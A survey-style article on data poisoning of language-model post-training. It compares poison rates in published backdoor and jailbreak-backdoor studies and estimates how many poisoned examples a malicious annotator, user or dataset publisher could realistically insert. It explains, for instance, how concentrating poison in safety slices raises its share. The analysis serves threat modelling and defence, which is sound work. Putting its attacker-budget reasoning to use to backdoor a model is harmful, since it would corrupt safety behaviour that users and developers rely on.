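# Experimental Poison Rates and Realistic Attacker Access to Post-Training Data

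## What is post-training poisoning, and how is its amount measured?

A pretrained language model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on example answers, train it on judgements about which answers are better, and then train it further with reinforcement learning. Much of the data for this comes from outside the developer's organisation, from contractors, users, public datasets and other companies' models. Post-training poisoning is the deliberate addition of bad data to this material so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants.

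Researchers studying post-training poisoning often assume that an attacker controls some share of the data, commonly 1 to 10 percent, and then measure the damage. Their experiments do not show whether a malicious annotator, dataset contributor, user or data vendor could supply that much. To tell which published conclusions would still hold if the realistic amount were much smaller, one has to know which data each kind of attacker can influence and what a given percentage is a percentage of.

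### Who supplies what at each stage

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Each training item is a prompt x with a response y, and training makes that response more probable by minimising −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y after x. Whoever writes the responses therefore determines the behaviour that SFT trains. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote responses for an SFT set of some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The prompts came from the contractors and from OpenAI's customers.

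Recent open recipes rely much more on models to write the responses. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the data behind a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The SFT mix for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has 2.27 million prompts, including 83,054 from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with chatbots, and 6,800 from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Another model, DeepSeek R1, wrote the responses to both, so a WildChat user could have got a prompt into the mix but not a response. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an Amazon recipe that took 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets and kept the prompts and responses as released, with no new human annotation. Many of those responses also came from models, but a dataset's publisher could have altered the prompts or the responses. The survey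 *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes organisations as typically depending on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions for instruction data, and calls such data hard to vet. Amazon's recipe fits the open-source part of that description well and the crowdsourcing part less well.

The next kind of data is the preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. A reward model learns from these pairs to give each response a score r. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where x is the prompt, y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the other, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), a malicious annotator can write the prompt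 and mark the worse response as the better one, but cannot write the responses, because a model generates them.

Developers can then use the reward model in PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The language model answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training raises the scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Humans label nothing at this stage, so an attacker can at most have misled the reward model beforehand and have prompts of the right kind in the PPO set. Rando and Tramèr assume that the PPO set contains such prompts, because the Anthropic procedure they followed reuses the reward model's prompts. A prompt that an OpenAI contractor wrote for InstructGPT would not have been in the PPO set, because its 31,000 prompts came only from customers.

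DPO trains on preference pairs without a reward model. It replaces the score r with a constant times log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which measures how much more probable the response has become since DPO began. A falsified pair therefore acts on the language model directly. But there may be no human annotator to falsify it. For the Olmo 3 reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues used a strong model, Qwen 3 32B, to write the chosen responses and a weak one, Qwen 3 0.6B, to write the rejected ones. The label depends only on which model wrote the response, so corrupting a human judge would not change it. The 200,000 prompts still came from other sources, including 40,701 from WildChat.

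Finally, in reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, the model attempts a problem several times, a program marks each attempt (by comparing a final answer or running tests on code, for example), and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* that this process uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker cannot poison it by falsifying them. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker can still poison such training through its tasks, without touching the checker. Amazon's reasoning stage used 121,161 prompts, some from public repositories and some synthetic. Current recipes also use language models, not just fixed-rule programs, to mark attempts. About a fifth of the 104,869 reinforcement learning prompts for the Olmo 3 reasoning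 model are general chat, and another language model judges the responses to those.

### Backdoors and poison without a trigger

A poisoned example is a training item that an attacker has added or altered to change the model's behaviour. It does not have to look wrong. It could be a pair with its label reversed, or an accurate answer that the attacker chose for its slant.

The vocabulary in this field is unsettled. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* and found that even "poisoning" has two meanings. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim trains the model as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker also interferes with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Annotators, contributors, users and data vendors do not run the training code, so they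 can carry out only data poisoning.

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is in the prompt. The trigger may be a fixed string, a writing style or a subject. Without it the model acts normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. Other poison is meant to affect every prompt, for example by making the model lean politically or refuse less. Fendley and colleagues use the term "identity trigger" for attacks that leave the prompt unchanged. Some attacks fall between these two types. The benchmark *PoisonForge* (2026) covers poison that makes the model produce unwanted content whenever a user asks for a particular kind of task, while the model's other output stays clean. In this benchmark, the attacker can insert only a small number of examples.

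A backdoor probably needs fewer poisoned examples than an attack meant to change all refusals, although this is an inference rather than a measured result. Clean data contain few or no examples with the secret trigger, so little in them directly counteracts the backdoor. Poison meant to change all refusals has to counteract every clean refusal in the dataset.

The usual measure of damage is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. If F is 1 for an output that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not, then over n test prompts

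attack success rate = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ) / n.

Some researchers let F take intermediate values, for instance to score the degree of toxicity. A backdoor's success rate means little unless the rate is low when the trigger is absent. Sanderson and colleagues measured the rate with and without the trigger, and inspected the outputs by hand to decide which were harmful. Rando and Tramèr measured how often a poisoned reward model still ranked the safe response higher, and how a clean reward model scored the final model's answers. Attack success rates in two papers can therefore measure different things.

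### Rate, count and slice rate

The poison rate is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of all examples in a stated dataset:

poison rate = p / N.

The poison rate depends on which dataset it is measured against. N also depends on how the poison is added, since some experimenters replace clean examples with poisoned ones and others insert poisoned examples into the full clean set. If an attacker inserts 10,000 examples into a clean set of 100,000, the poison is 10 percent of the clean set but 9.1 percent of the final one. The difference is negligible for a few hundred poisoned examples in a million.

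The poison count, p, is the number of distinct poisoned examples, however often training repeats them. OpenAI trained on the InstructGPT SFT set for 16 epochs, so ten poisoned examples in it would have produced 160 exposures, but the count would still have been ten. The poison rate would also have stayed the same, because the clean examples repeat too. But developers can also repeat only part of a mix, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they used some mathematics and coding prompts up to 16 times with different responses. This dilutes any poison in the chat data, and the attacker cannot control which parts developers repeat.

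A slice is the part of a dataset that covers one kind of task, such as refusals of harmful requests. Where all the poison falls within one slice of S examples,

slice rate = p / S, and poison rate = slice rate × S / N.

Sanderson and colleagues use an SFT set of 24,500 examples, made up of 4,500 refusals and 20,000 ordinary instructions. They calculate the SFT poison rate over the refusals only, so a rate of 2 percent means 90 poisoned examples, or 0.37 percent of the full set. A reader who takes the 2 percent as a share of the full set will overestimate the number of examples the attacker had to poison by a factor of more than five.

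A third percentage appears when one counts tokens, the word fragments on which training actually operates. In the SFT mix of Chang and colleagues, mathematics makes up 12.7 percent of the examples but 29.4 percent of the tokens that the model learns to produce, because worked solutions are long. Suppose an attacker had placed 1,000 examples of average length in one category of that mix. The published totals give these shares:

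| Category with the 1,000 poisoned examples | Share of the category | Share of all examples | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.18% | 0.011% | 0.036% |
| General chat | 0.063% | 0.011% | 0.008% |
| General agent | 0.028% | 0.011% | 0.004% |

Each row gives three percentages for one attack, and in the first row the largest is about 16 times the smallest. The share of all examples is the same in every row, even though 1,000 coding-agent examples contain about nine times as much training text as 1,000 general-agent examples. A percentage reported alone therefore leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, though the table doesn't show which of the three best predicts damage.

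In preference data, the poison rate can depend on whether one counts prompts or pairs of responses. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attacker reverses the rankings for 1 percent of the prompts, all with nine responses, while every clean prompt has four. The attacker then controls nearly 6 percent of the pairs. For InstructGPT, 1 percent would have been the better measure of the attacker's influence, because the training loss averaged over the pairs from each prompt and so gave every prompt equal weight. If a developer had instead shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the attacker's influence would have been closer to 6 percent.

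### An example pipeline

Real pipelines differ too much for percentages from one to apply to another, so a fixed example helps with conversions. The invented pipeline used here has 100,000 SFT examples and 1,000,000 preference pairs, and 50,000 of those pairs are about safety. That 5 percent share is plausible. By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, safety datasets supply about 4 percent of the SFT prompts for the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model and about 6 percent of the DPO prompts.

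Let an attacker get 250 poisoned pairs into the preference data, all of them about safety. Then

- 250 / 1,000,000 = 0.025 percent of all preference pairs
- 250 / 50,000 = 0.5 percent of the safety pairs.

The poison count is 250 in both lines. The percentages differ by a factor of 20 only because their denominators differ, and that factor applies only because the attacker targeted safety data. If the 250 pairs had been distributed at random across the dataset, only 12 or 13 would have been about safety.

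In the example pipeline, a poison rate of 5 percent is 2,500 pairs if measured against the safety pairs, but 50,000 pairs if measured against all the preference data, which is as many as the whole safety slice contains. When an experiment's dataset consists only of safety pairs, a reported rate of "5 percent" can mean 5 percent of safety pairs. Rando and Tramèr trained their reward models on harmlessness data alone, so 0.5 percent in their paper is 212 pairs. In the example pipeline, the same 212 pairs would be 0.42 percent of the safety slice and 0.021 percent of all pairs.

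### Rates and budgets

An attacker budget is the number and kind of examples that a given attacker could get into training. One finds it by looking at contracts, quotas, payment, filters and access. Papers often use "budget" for something else. Sanderson and colleagues, for instance, write of a budget constraint but mean the poison rate they set for each stage, which is an experimenter's choice rather than a fact about an attacker.

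An attacker's budget should specify the kind of examples the attacker controls as well as the number. For InstructGPT, OpenAI limited the prompt data to 200 prompts per user ID. A customer with one account therefore had a budget of at most 200 prompts, with no control over the labels or responses. That is about 0.6 percent of the 31,000 PPO prompts. If OpenAI had collected a hundred times as many prompts under the same limit, the customer's budget would still have been 200 prompts, but the percentage would have dropped to 0.006.

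The attacker is worse off in the larger dataset if damage depends on the poisoning rate, but not if it depends on the number of poisoned examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed hardly grows with the dataset, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. If that holds generally, a rate of 0.006 percent is not reassuring unless we know how many examples it represents.

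## What poison rates do published experiments use, and why?

Published experiments usually poison 1 to 10 percent of the training data, which amounts to anywhere from 10 examples to more than 5,000 because the datasets vary widely in size.

Some studies attack SFT alone. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) trained models on ten small classification datasets and inserted 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of them. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023), the attacker replaces ordinary responses with ones that mention a brand or refuse a harmless request. *PoisonForge* uses the smallest training set, with 10 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones.

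Other experiments attack preference data, and most of them also attack the SFT data taken from it. The four compared here all use HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people compared chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the harmlessness part. So did *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which used a family of natural phrases as triggers instead of one fixed string. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) poisoned the helpfulness part and also SHP, a larger dataset built from Reddit votes. It used best-of-N training, in which the model writes several answers, the reward model picks the best and the model trains on that one. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) poisoned HH-RLHF and a second public dataset, UltraFeedback, to compare 22 models.

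| Study | Stage attacked | Clean dataset | Rates tested | Poison count | Percentage of what | How the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | SFT | about 5,000 examples | 0.4–8% | 20–400 | all SFT examples | users' prompts and openly contributed datasets |
| *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* | SFT | 52,000 examples | 1–10% | 520–5,200 | all SFT examples | anonymous volunteers in crowdsourcing projects |
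| Rando and Tramèr | SFT, reward model, PPO | about 42,500 pairs | 0.5–10% | 212–4,253 | harmlessness pairs | an annotator |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, SHP | SFT, reward model, best-of-N | 349,000 pairs on 39,000 prompts | 1%; 5.1% | 3,500 pairs; 2,000 SFT examples | all pairs; SFT examples | public preference datasets that developers reuse |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | SFT, reward model, best-of-N | 44,000 pairs | 4.6%; 2.3% | 2,000 pairs; 1,000 SFT examples | helpfulness pairs; SFT examples | public preference datasets that developers reuse |
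| Fu and colleagues | DPO | HH-RLHF (86,000 pairs or more) and UltraFeedback | 3% and 5%, plus a sweep from 0.01 to 5% on HH-RLHF | 2,600 or more at 3% of HH-RLHF | all pairs in the dataset | annotators or outside models whose work developers cannot fully trace |
| Dutta and colleagues | SFT, DPO | about 42,500 pairs | 1% and 10% | about 425 and 4,250 | harmlessness pairs | an annotator |
| *PoisonForge* | SFT | 1,000 examples | 1%, and 2% in one test | 10 and 20 | clean examples | unverified data from public repositories or vendors |

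Some of these figures are conversions. The percentages for Wan and colleagues are their reported counts divided by roughly 5,000. The counts for *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* and for Dutta and colleagues are their reported rates multiplied by the size of the dataset. The figure of 86,000 pairs for HH-RLHF includes only the two parts that the other studies used, so it is a minimum. One line in Rando and Tramèr's text gives their lowest rate as 0.05 percent, which is a misprint for 0.5 percent.

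Baumgärtner and colleagues are unusually clear about their denominators. In SHP, each prompt has about nine preference pairs, but SFT uses only the best-voted reply to each prompt. The same attack therefore poisons 1 percent of the preference data and 5.1 percent of the SFT data, and either figure accurately describes it. In HH-RLHF, the preference data has the higher rate, at 4.6 percent compared with 2.3 percent for the SFT data.

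The slice rate in *GREAT*, meaning the share of violent prompts that are poisoned, is much higher than the reported poison rate. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent prompts, of which they found 8,578 in the harmlessness data. If their rates are shares of all the harmlessness pairs, the only pairs in their DPO stage, then the attacker controls about half of the violent prompts at the 10 percent setting and about 5 percent at the 1 percent setting.

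The last column of the table shows how an attacker might gain access, but not how they would come to supply 500 or 4,000 examples. Rando and Tramèr say only that an adversary could reasonably control "some fraction" of the data. Baumgärtner and colleagues note that adding a large amount of poison would be unrealistic, but they don't work out how much is too much. Wan and colleagues come closest to an attacker budget because they use a number of examples (50 to 500 in a much larger pool) instead of a share, but that number is also an assumption.

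Two papers justify their attacks with a means of access that does not fit their data very well. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* cites volunteers who sign up anonymously, but GPT-4 wrote the responses in the 52,000 examples, so no volunteer could have written a bad one. Fu and colleagues cite developers' reliance on crowdsourced annotation, but in one of their two attacks the attacker rewrites the preferred response. An annotator who only compares two responses cannot do this, because it requires write access to the dataset.

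### Why the rates are high

The most basic reason is that the public datasets are small. Rando and Tramèr explain that they could not afford to collect their own preference data, which would have taken crowdworkers and a series of models at different stages of training, so they used the data Anthropic had released. In a small dataset, a low rate leaves too few poisoned examples to test. One example in a set of 1,000 is 0.1 percent, and 0.01 percent of the harmlessness pairs is four pairs. In the example pipeline, 0.01 percent of the preference data would be 100 pairs, enough for an experiment.

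The same number of poisoned examples is a higher percentage of a small dataset. A hundred poisoned examples are 2 percent of the training data in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, but they would be 0.1 percent of the example pipeline's SFT set. Rando and Tramèr poison 0.5 to 10 percent of their preference data. The top of that range is 4,253 pairs, which would be only 0.43 percent of the pipeline's million preference pairs. To match their percentages, an attacker would have to poison 5,000 to 100,000 of the pipeline's pairs. Souly and colleagues criticise pretraining research for the same reason. Researchers there assume a fixed rate, such as 0.1 percent, which implies an unrealistic volume of poison for larger models because they train on more data.

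Training runs cost money, which keeps the datasets small. Each extra poison rate, model, trigger or random seed needs another run. The *PoisonForge* experiments took about 550 runs of half an hour each on Nvidia H100 chips, or 275 GPU-hours. If the time per run grew in proportion to the data, the same experiments on 100,000 examples would take around 27,500 GPU-hours. Searching for the most effective examples to poison takes more computing time, and *Pick Your Poison* (2026) puts a successful attack at about 76 GPU-hours for a single mini benchmark. To save money, Rando and Tramèr used only the smaller of their two reward models when they ran the full pipeline, and Baumgärtner and colleagues limited the size of theirs. A run at 10 percent poison takes about as long as one at 1 percent, so cost does not directly favour the higher rate. But it limits how many rates researchers test, and they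 are unlikely to spend many of their runs on rates where they expect to see no effect.

Researchers also need an effect they can measure. Fu and colleagues say they chose 3 and 5 percent so that the poison would take effect. That is sensible for a benchmark, because an attack that fails on all 22 models cannot show which are more vulnerable. For similar reasons, the *PoisonForge* models were trained for up to six epochs so that the full effect of a 1 percent budget would show. Low rates also produce noisy results. Wan and colleagues found that results varied between training runs, and they had to average three runs before more poison reliably meant more damage.

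If researchers choose a poison rate because the attack works at that rate, the rate is little evidence of the least poison that would have been enough. In their review, Fendley and colleagues recorded how much data each attack poisoned and, separately, whether its authors had tested how much it needed, but they recorded the amount only as a percentage.

Researchers choose these rates partly out of habit. Fu and colleagues cite *Best-of-Venom* as the precedent for their poisoning rates, and Dutta and colleagues took their annotator, dataset and training set-up from Rando and Tramèr. Such borrowing makes results easier to compare, but it also means that an assumption one group made for convenience can become the standard. It is harder to document how much of the habit comes from image classification, because these authors do not cite image research as the reason for their percentages. Rates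 in that older field were higher still, so 1 percent would have looked cautious by comparison. Newer attacks on reasoning models also use rates at the low end, and *Thought-Transfer* (2026) tests values that include 2 percent.

### What practitioners reported in 2023

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the assumptions in attack papers with what people who build AI systems reported. Their data on the papers came from an earlier literature survey by Cinà and colleagues, which concentrates on image tasks. Of 16 papers on poisoning, defined here as attacks that try to reduce a model's overall accuracy, 13 altered 10 to 30 percent of the training data and the other 3 altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10 to 30 percent and 12 altered less. The lower rates for backdoors fit the expectation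 that a backdoor needs less poison.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners between 21 April and 6 July 2023. Of these, 71.6 percent said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6 percent said anyone could. To use a backdoor, an attacker must also be able to send inputs to the finished model, and only 4.7 percent said outsiders could do both.

Closed training data can still include public data that someone may have tampered with earlier, so the questionnaire also covered the share of data from public sources. About 30 percent of participants used no public data, and another 20 percent used some but took less than 10 percent of their data from public sources. Up to 30 percent of participants took more than 30 percent of their data from public sources. The least common answer, given by fewer than 11 percent, was between 10 and 30 percent, although that is the range assumed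 in most of the attack papers. About a fifth did not answer.

The survey supports the complaint that attack researchers had been too generous to the attacker, but it cannot be used to estimate a poison rate for language model post-training. The participants worked on AI of all kinds, in fields such as healthcare and car manufacturing, and Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The share of data that is public also does not show how much of it an attacker wrote. If a company takes 60 percent of its data from the web, an attacker might have written only a few pages of it.

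The 71.6 percent figure is also limited to third parties, and the questionnaire treated access within a company, including by employees and clients, as a separate level. Contract annotators and data vendors, two of the attackers who matter most for post-training, may well not count as third parties.

### The same dispute in federated learning

Researchers had this argument two years earlier about federated learning, in which many devices each train a shared model on their own data and send the resulting changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send harmful changes. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) pointed out that the leading attack papers assumed an attacker controlled up to 25 percent of devices. For Gboard, Google's keyboard app with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones.

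They then repeated the attacks, along with stronger ones of their own, at fractions they considered practical. For an attacker who can only change the data on the devices, they used 0.1 percent of devices. For one who can also control the changes each device sends, which is much harder to arrange, they used 0.01 percent. The server in these tests simply averaged what it received, with no defence. The model's accuracy on three standard datasets was as follows:

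| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of devices | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

At realistic fractions of compromised devices, poisoned data reduced accuracy by at most two points, whereas earlier papers had claimed that a single compromised device could stop such a system from learning properly. When the server used existing defences, even attackers with 1 percent of devices reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against poisoned data. OpenAI's limit of 200 InstructGPT prompts per user ID is a similar measure, although Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test such limits on language models.

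They conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. The table supports this for poisoned data, but the description is generous for the last column, where an attacker with one device in 10,000 lowered results on two of the three datasets by nine or ten points. Even that small a fraction of Gboard's devices is 100,000 phones.

There are two reasons not to extend the reassuring result to post-training. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors, which are a large part of the post-training literature. Averaging also limits each device's influence to its share of the devices, so a small fraction has little weight by design. An SFT set has no such averaging over contributors, and Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. Shejwalkar and colleagues' method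 of establishing what an attacker could plausibly control before measuring the damage does carry over, whereas most of the studies in the first table start from a rate.

### What high rates are good for

High rates are useful for bounding the worst case. If an attack fails when 10 percent of the data is poisoned, it will probably also fail at 0.1 percent, so developers can learn more about realistic attackers from a failure at a high rate than from a success. This reasoning assumes that more poison does at least as much damage, which seems right on average even if single runs are exceptions. It does not extend to defences, because a filter that finds thousands of similar examples may miss a dozen.

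High poison rates also help researchers see how poisoning works. Rando and Tramèr could see that a reward model is much easier to corrupt than the language model trained on its scores only because they raised the rate until both were corrupted. This took a rate of 5 percent, which they say may be impractical. Fu and colleagues needed a wide range of rates to fit a curve relating the amount of poison to its effect, because the lowest rates alone would have given them little to fit.

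Finally, a high poison rate can be realistic when the victim's dataset is small. The attacker in *PoisonForge* targets people who download unvetted data to adapt a model for their own use. Getting ten examples into a set of 1,000 does not take unusual access, and GPT-4o can write them at negligible cost. A rate of 1 percent is a modest assumption for that victim, but it would mean about 90,000 poisoned examples in the Amazon recipe, which has 9.01 million SFT examples.

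## How much data could one malicious annotator supply?

If the work were split equally, each annotator in the pools for which figures exist would supply between less than 0.01 percent and 2.5 percent of the data. The busiest annotators do several times more than an equal share, and someone who worked only on safety data could supply several percent of it.

### Documented annotator pools

Ouyang and colleagues kept the pool of InstructGPT contractors small so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time. About 40 contractors ranked responses to 33,207 training prompts, or about 830 prompts each if the work was split equally. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairs, so one contractor would have supplied about 5,000 to 30,000 pairs. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

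Anthropic's early data was even more concentrated. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes about 162,000 comparisons, 44,000 of them on harmlessness, from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork. At one point in the project, roughly 20 workers had supplied about 80 percent of the data, or 4 percent each on average, though the pool later changed. If the harmlessness data was equally concentrated, each of those workers supplied nearly 1,800 harmlessness comparisons on average.

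Rando and Tramèr modelled their attacker on an annotator in this pipeline. They thought a 5 percent poison rate might be impractical. That rate comes to about 2,100 pairs, which is too many for a random member of a large crowd to supply. But one unusually busy worker in this pipeline, or two typical members of the top 20, could have supplied that many by falsifying most of their work, if nobody noticed.

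Later public datasets involved far more people. For *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses for Nvidia. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset created by more than 13,500 volunteers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset whose 3,603 annotators made a median of 67 comparisons each.

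| Data | People | Items | Items per person, if equal | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, busiest workers only | about 20 | 80% of 162,000 comparisons | 6,500 | 4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, rankings | about 40 | 33,207 prompts | 830 | 2.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, SFT | about 40 | 12,725 examples | 318 | 2.5% |
| *HelpSteer* | about 200 | 37,120 rated responses | 186 | 0.5% |
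| Wang and colleagues | over 6,400 | 121,428 votes on 40,476 pairs | 19 | 0.016% |
| Kilcher and colleagues | over 13,500 | 152,867 messages | 11 | 0.007% |

The equal shares at the bottom of the table are a poor guide to how much data a determined person could supply. Kilcher and colleagues report that a few "power users" wrote a significant proportion of the OpenAssistant data, and that some may have used automated tools to enter it. In Community Alignment, the busiest annotator completed 249 conversations, compared with a median of 26. That is nearly ten times the median, but only around 0.3 percent of all conversations if the mean was close to the median.

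Commercial developers now publish much less about their annotators. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found little about how developers select and train annotators, and no headcount for Meta's Llama models. Recent numbers therefore come mostly from journalists. OpenAI projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox (2026) obtained for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the technology news site 404 Media. If the contractors on a project that size contributed equally, each would supply at most 0.01 percent of the data.

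A platform's total headcount is a poor guide to one annotator's share of a dataset, because its workers are spread across many projects for many clients. Scale AI's platform Outlier has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026), and its competitor Mercor reports about 30,000 a week. But 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on Mercor's workers, describes a pseudonymous writer's project with a few hundred people. In a team of 300, an equal share is 0.33 percent, a hundred times the share calculated from Mercor's weekly workforce.

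### A formula for one person's share

Suppose A people produce N items between them. If they all do the same amount, each supplies N / A items, and

share of one person = 1 / A.

If the T busiest people produce a fraction f of the data, each produces f / T of it on average. For Anthropic's workers, this average is 0.8 / 20, or 4 percent. The busiest person may produce much more.

When the working pace is known, it is better to count items directly. An annotator who completes d items a day for t days, and poisons all of them, supplies

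p = d × t

poison rate = p / N

slice rate = w × p / S,

where w is the fraction of the person's work that falls within a slice of S examples. The result is a ceiling. An attacker who wants to keep the job may poison one item in ten, and p is then a tenth as large.

A group of k people working at the same pace can supply k times as much as one person, but one person with k accounts usually cannot, because the extra accounts do not add working time. If each account may submit at most c items, the person's limit is the smaller of k × c and d × t. Extra accounts therefore help someone who has reached a quota or automated the work.

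They also help where several people judge the same pair. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent judgements on each pair and kept the three that agreed best, while MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs described in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), has four annotations for each. In such data an annotator supplies votes, and one vote rarely decides a label. If a group casts a fraction s of all votes, and the assignment is random with three votes on each pair, it holds at least two of the three on

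3s² − 2s³

of the pairs. A group with 10 percent of the votes would have a majority on 2.8 percent of the pairs, and a group with 1 percent on only 0.03 percent. Ten colluding annotators among the 6,400 who worked for Wang and colleagues could expect a majority on less than one pair in the whole dataset. With a single annotator per pair, as in most of the InstructGPT comparisons, the same ten people would have controlled every label they gave.

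### Sixty pairs a day for fifty days

Take an annotator on the example pipeline who judges 60 pairs a day and stays for 50 working days. That makes 3,000 pairs, or

- 3,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.3 percent of all preference pairs
- 3,000 / 50,000 = 6 percent of the safety pairs, if the annotator works on nothing else.

If the same person instead received pairs at random, about 150 of the 3,000 would concern safety, which is 0.3 percent of the slice.

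Two sources suggest that the round figure of 60 comparisons a day is reasonable. *DOC* (2022), a study of machine-written stories, paid workers $1.20 for each comparison and aimed for about $20 an hour, which implies 3.6 minutes per comparison. At that speed, 60 comparisons take about 3.6 hours, and an eight-hour day yields 133. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gathered 22,000 comparisons in the last phase of their project, which lasted about five weeks. If 20 people again did 80 percent of the work and worked five days a week, each produced about 35 usable comparisons a day, a slower pace. These workers also had to write the messages in the conversation, and the dataset leaves out comparisons where they had almost no preference.

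| Pace | Pairs in 50 days | Share of all pairs | Share of safety pairs, if the person does only those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 a day, estimated from Anthropic's data | 1,750 | 0.18% | 3.5% |
| 60 a day | 3,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 133 a day, from the *DOC* pay rate | 6,650 | 0.67% | 13.3% |

*Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. As a rough check, someone who made 60 comparisons a day, five days a week, for 14 weeks would have supplied 4,200 of them, or 0.3 percent. At that rate, Meta would have needed about 340 people to produce the full set.

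The length of the job is the less certain part of the calculation. The busiest annotator in Community Alignment made perhaps 640 comparisons, far short of 3,000, whereas the top 20 annotators at Anthropic may have averaged about 6,500. Katya's first project at Mercor stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. An attacker on that project would have had two days' work in the dataset, if the client used it.

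At the assumed pace, one annotator who works only on safety can poison more than 5 percent of the safety pairs in the example pipeline. Poisoning 5 percent of all the preference data would take 17 people, each poisoning every pair they worked on. An experimental rate of 5 percent is therefore plausible as a share of the safety pairs but implausible as a share of all the preference data. If the lone safety annotator poisons only a tenth of their pairs to avoid attention, they supply 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.6 percent of the safety pairs.

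An annotator's share of the data can also depend on when they worked. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of post-training in which the reward model was trained on all the preference data collected so far, but DPO used only the latest batches. An annotator who joined late would have supplied a larger share of the DPO data than of the reward model's data, while one who left early might have had no pairs in the final DPO run.

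### What an annotator gets to choose

An attacker can do more with 3,000 pairs if they write the prompts than if they only judge responses, and annotation jobs vary a good deal in whether annotators write prompts.

| Task | Who writes the prompt | Who judges | Who writes the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, comparisons | the annotator | the same annotator | a model |
| Ouyang and colleagues, SFT | contractors for 89%, customers for the rest | nobody | a contractor |
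| Ouyang and colleagues, rankings | customers for 80%, contractors for the rest | usually one contractor | a model |
| Touvron and colleagues, comparisons | the annotator | the same annotator | a model |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, comparisons | the annotator | the same annotator | a model, sometimes with the annotator's edits |
| Wang and colleagues | chatbot users | three to five annotators | a model |
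| Katya's first Mercor project | the worker | the worker sets the criteria | the worker |

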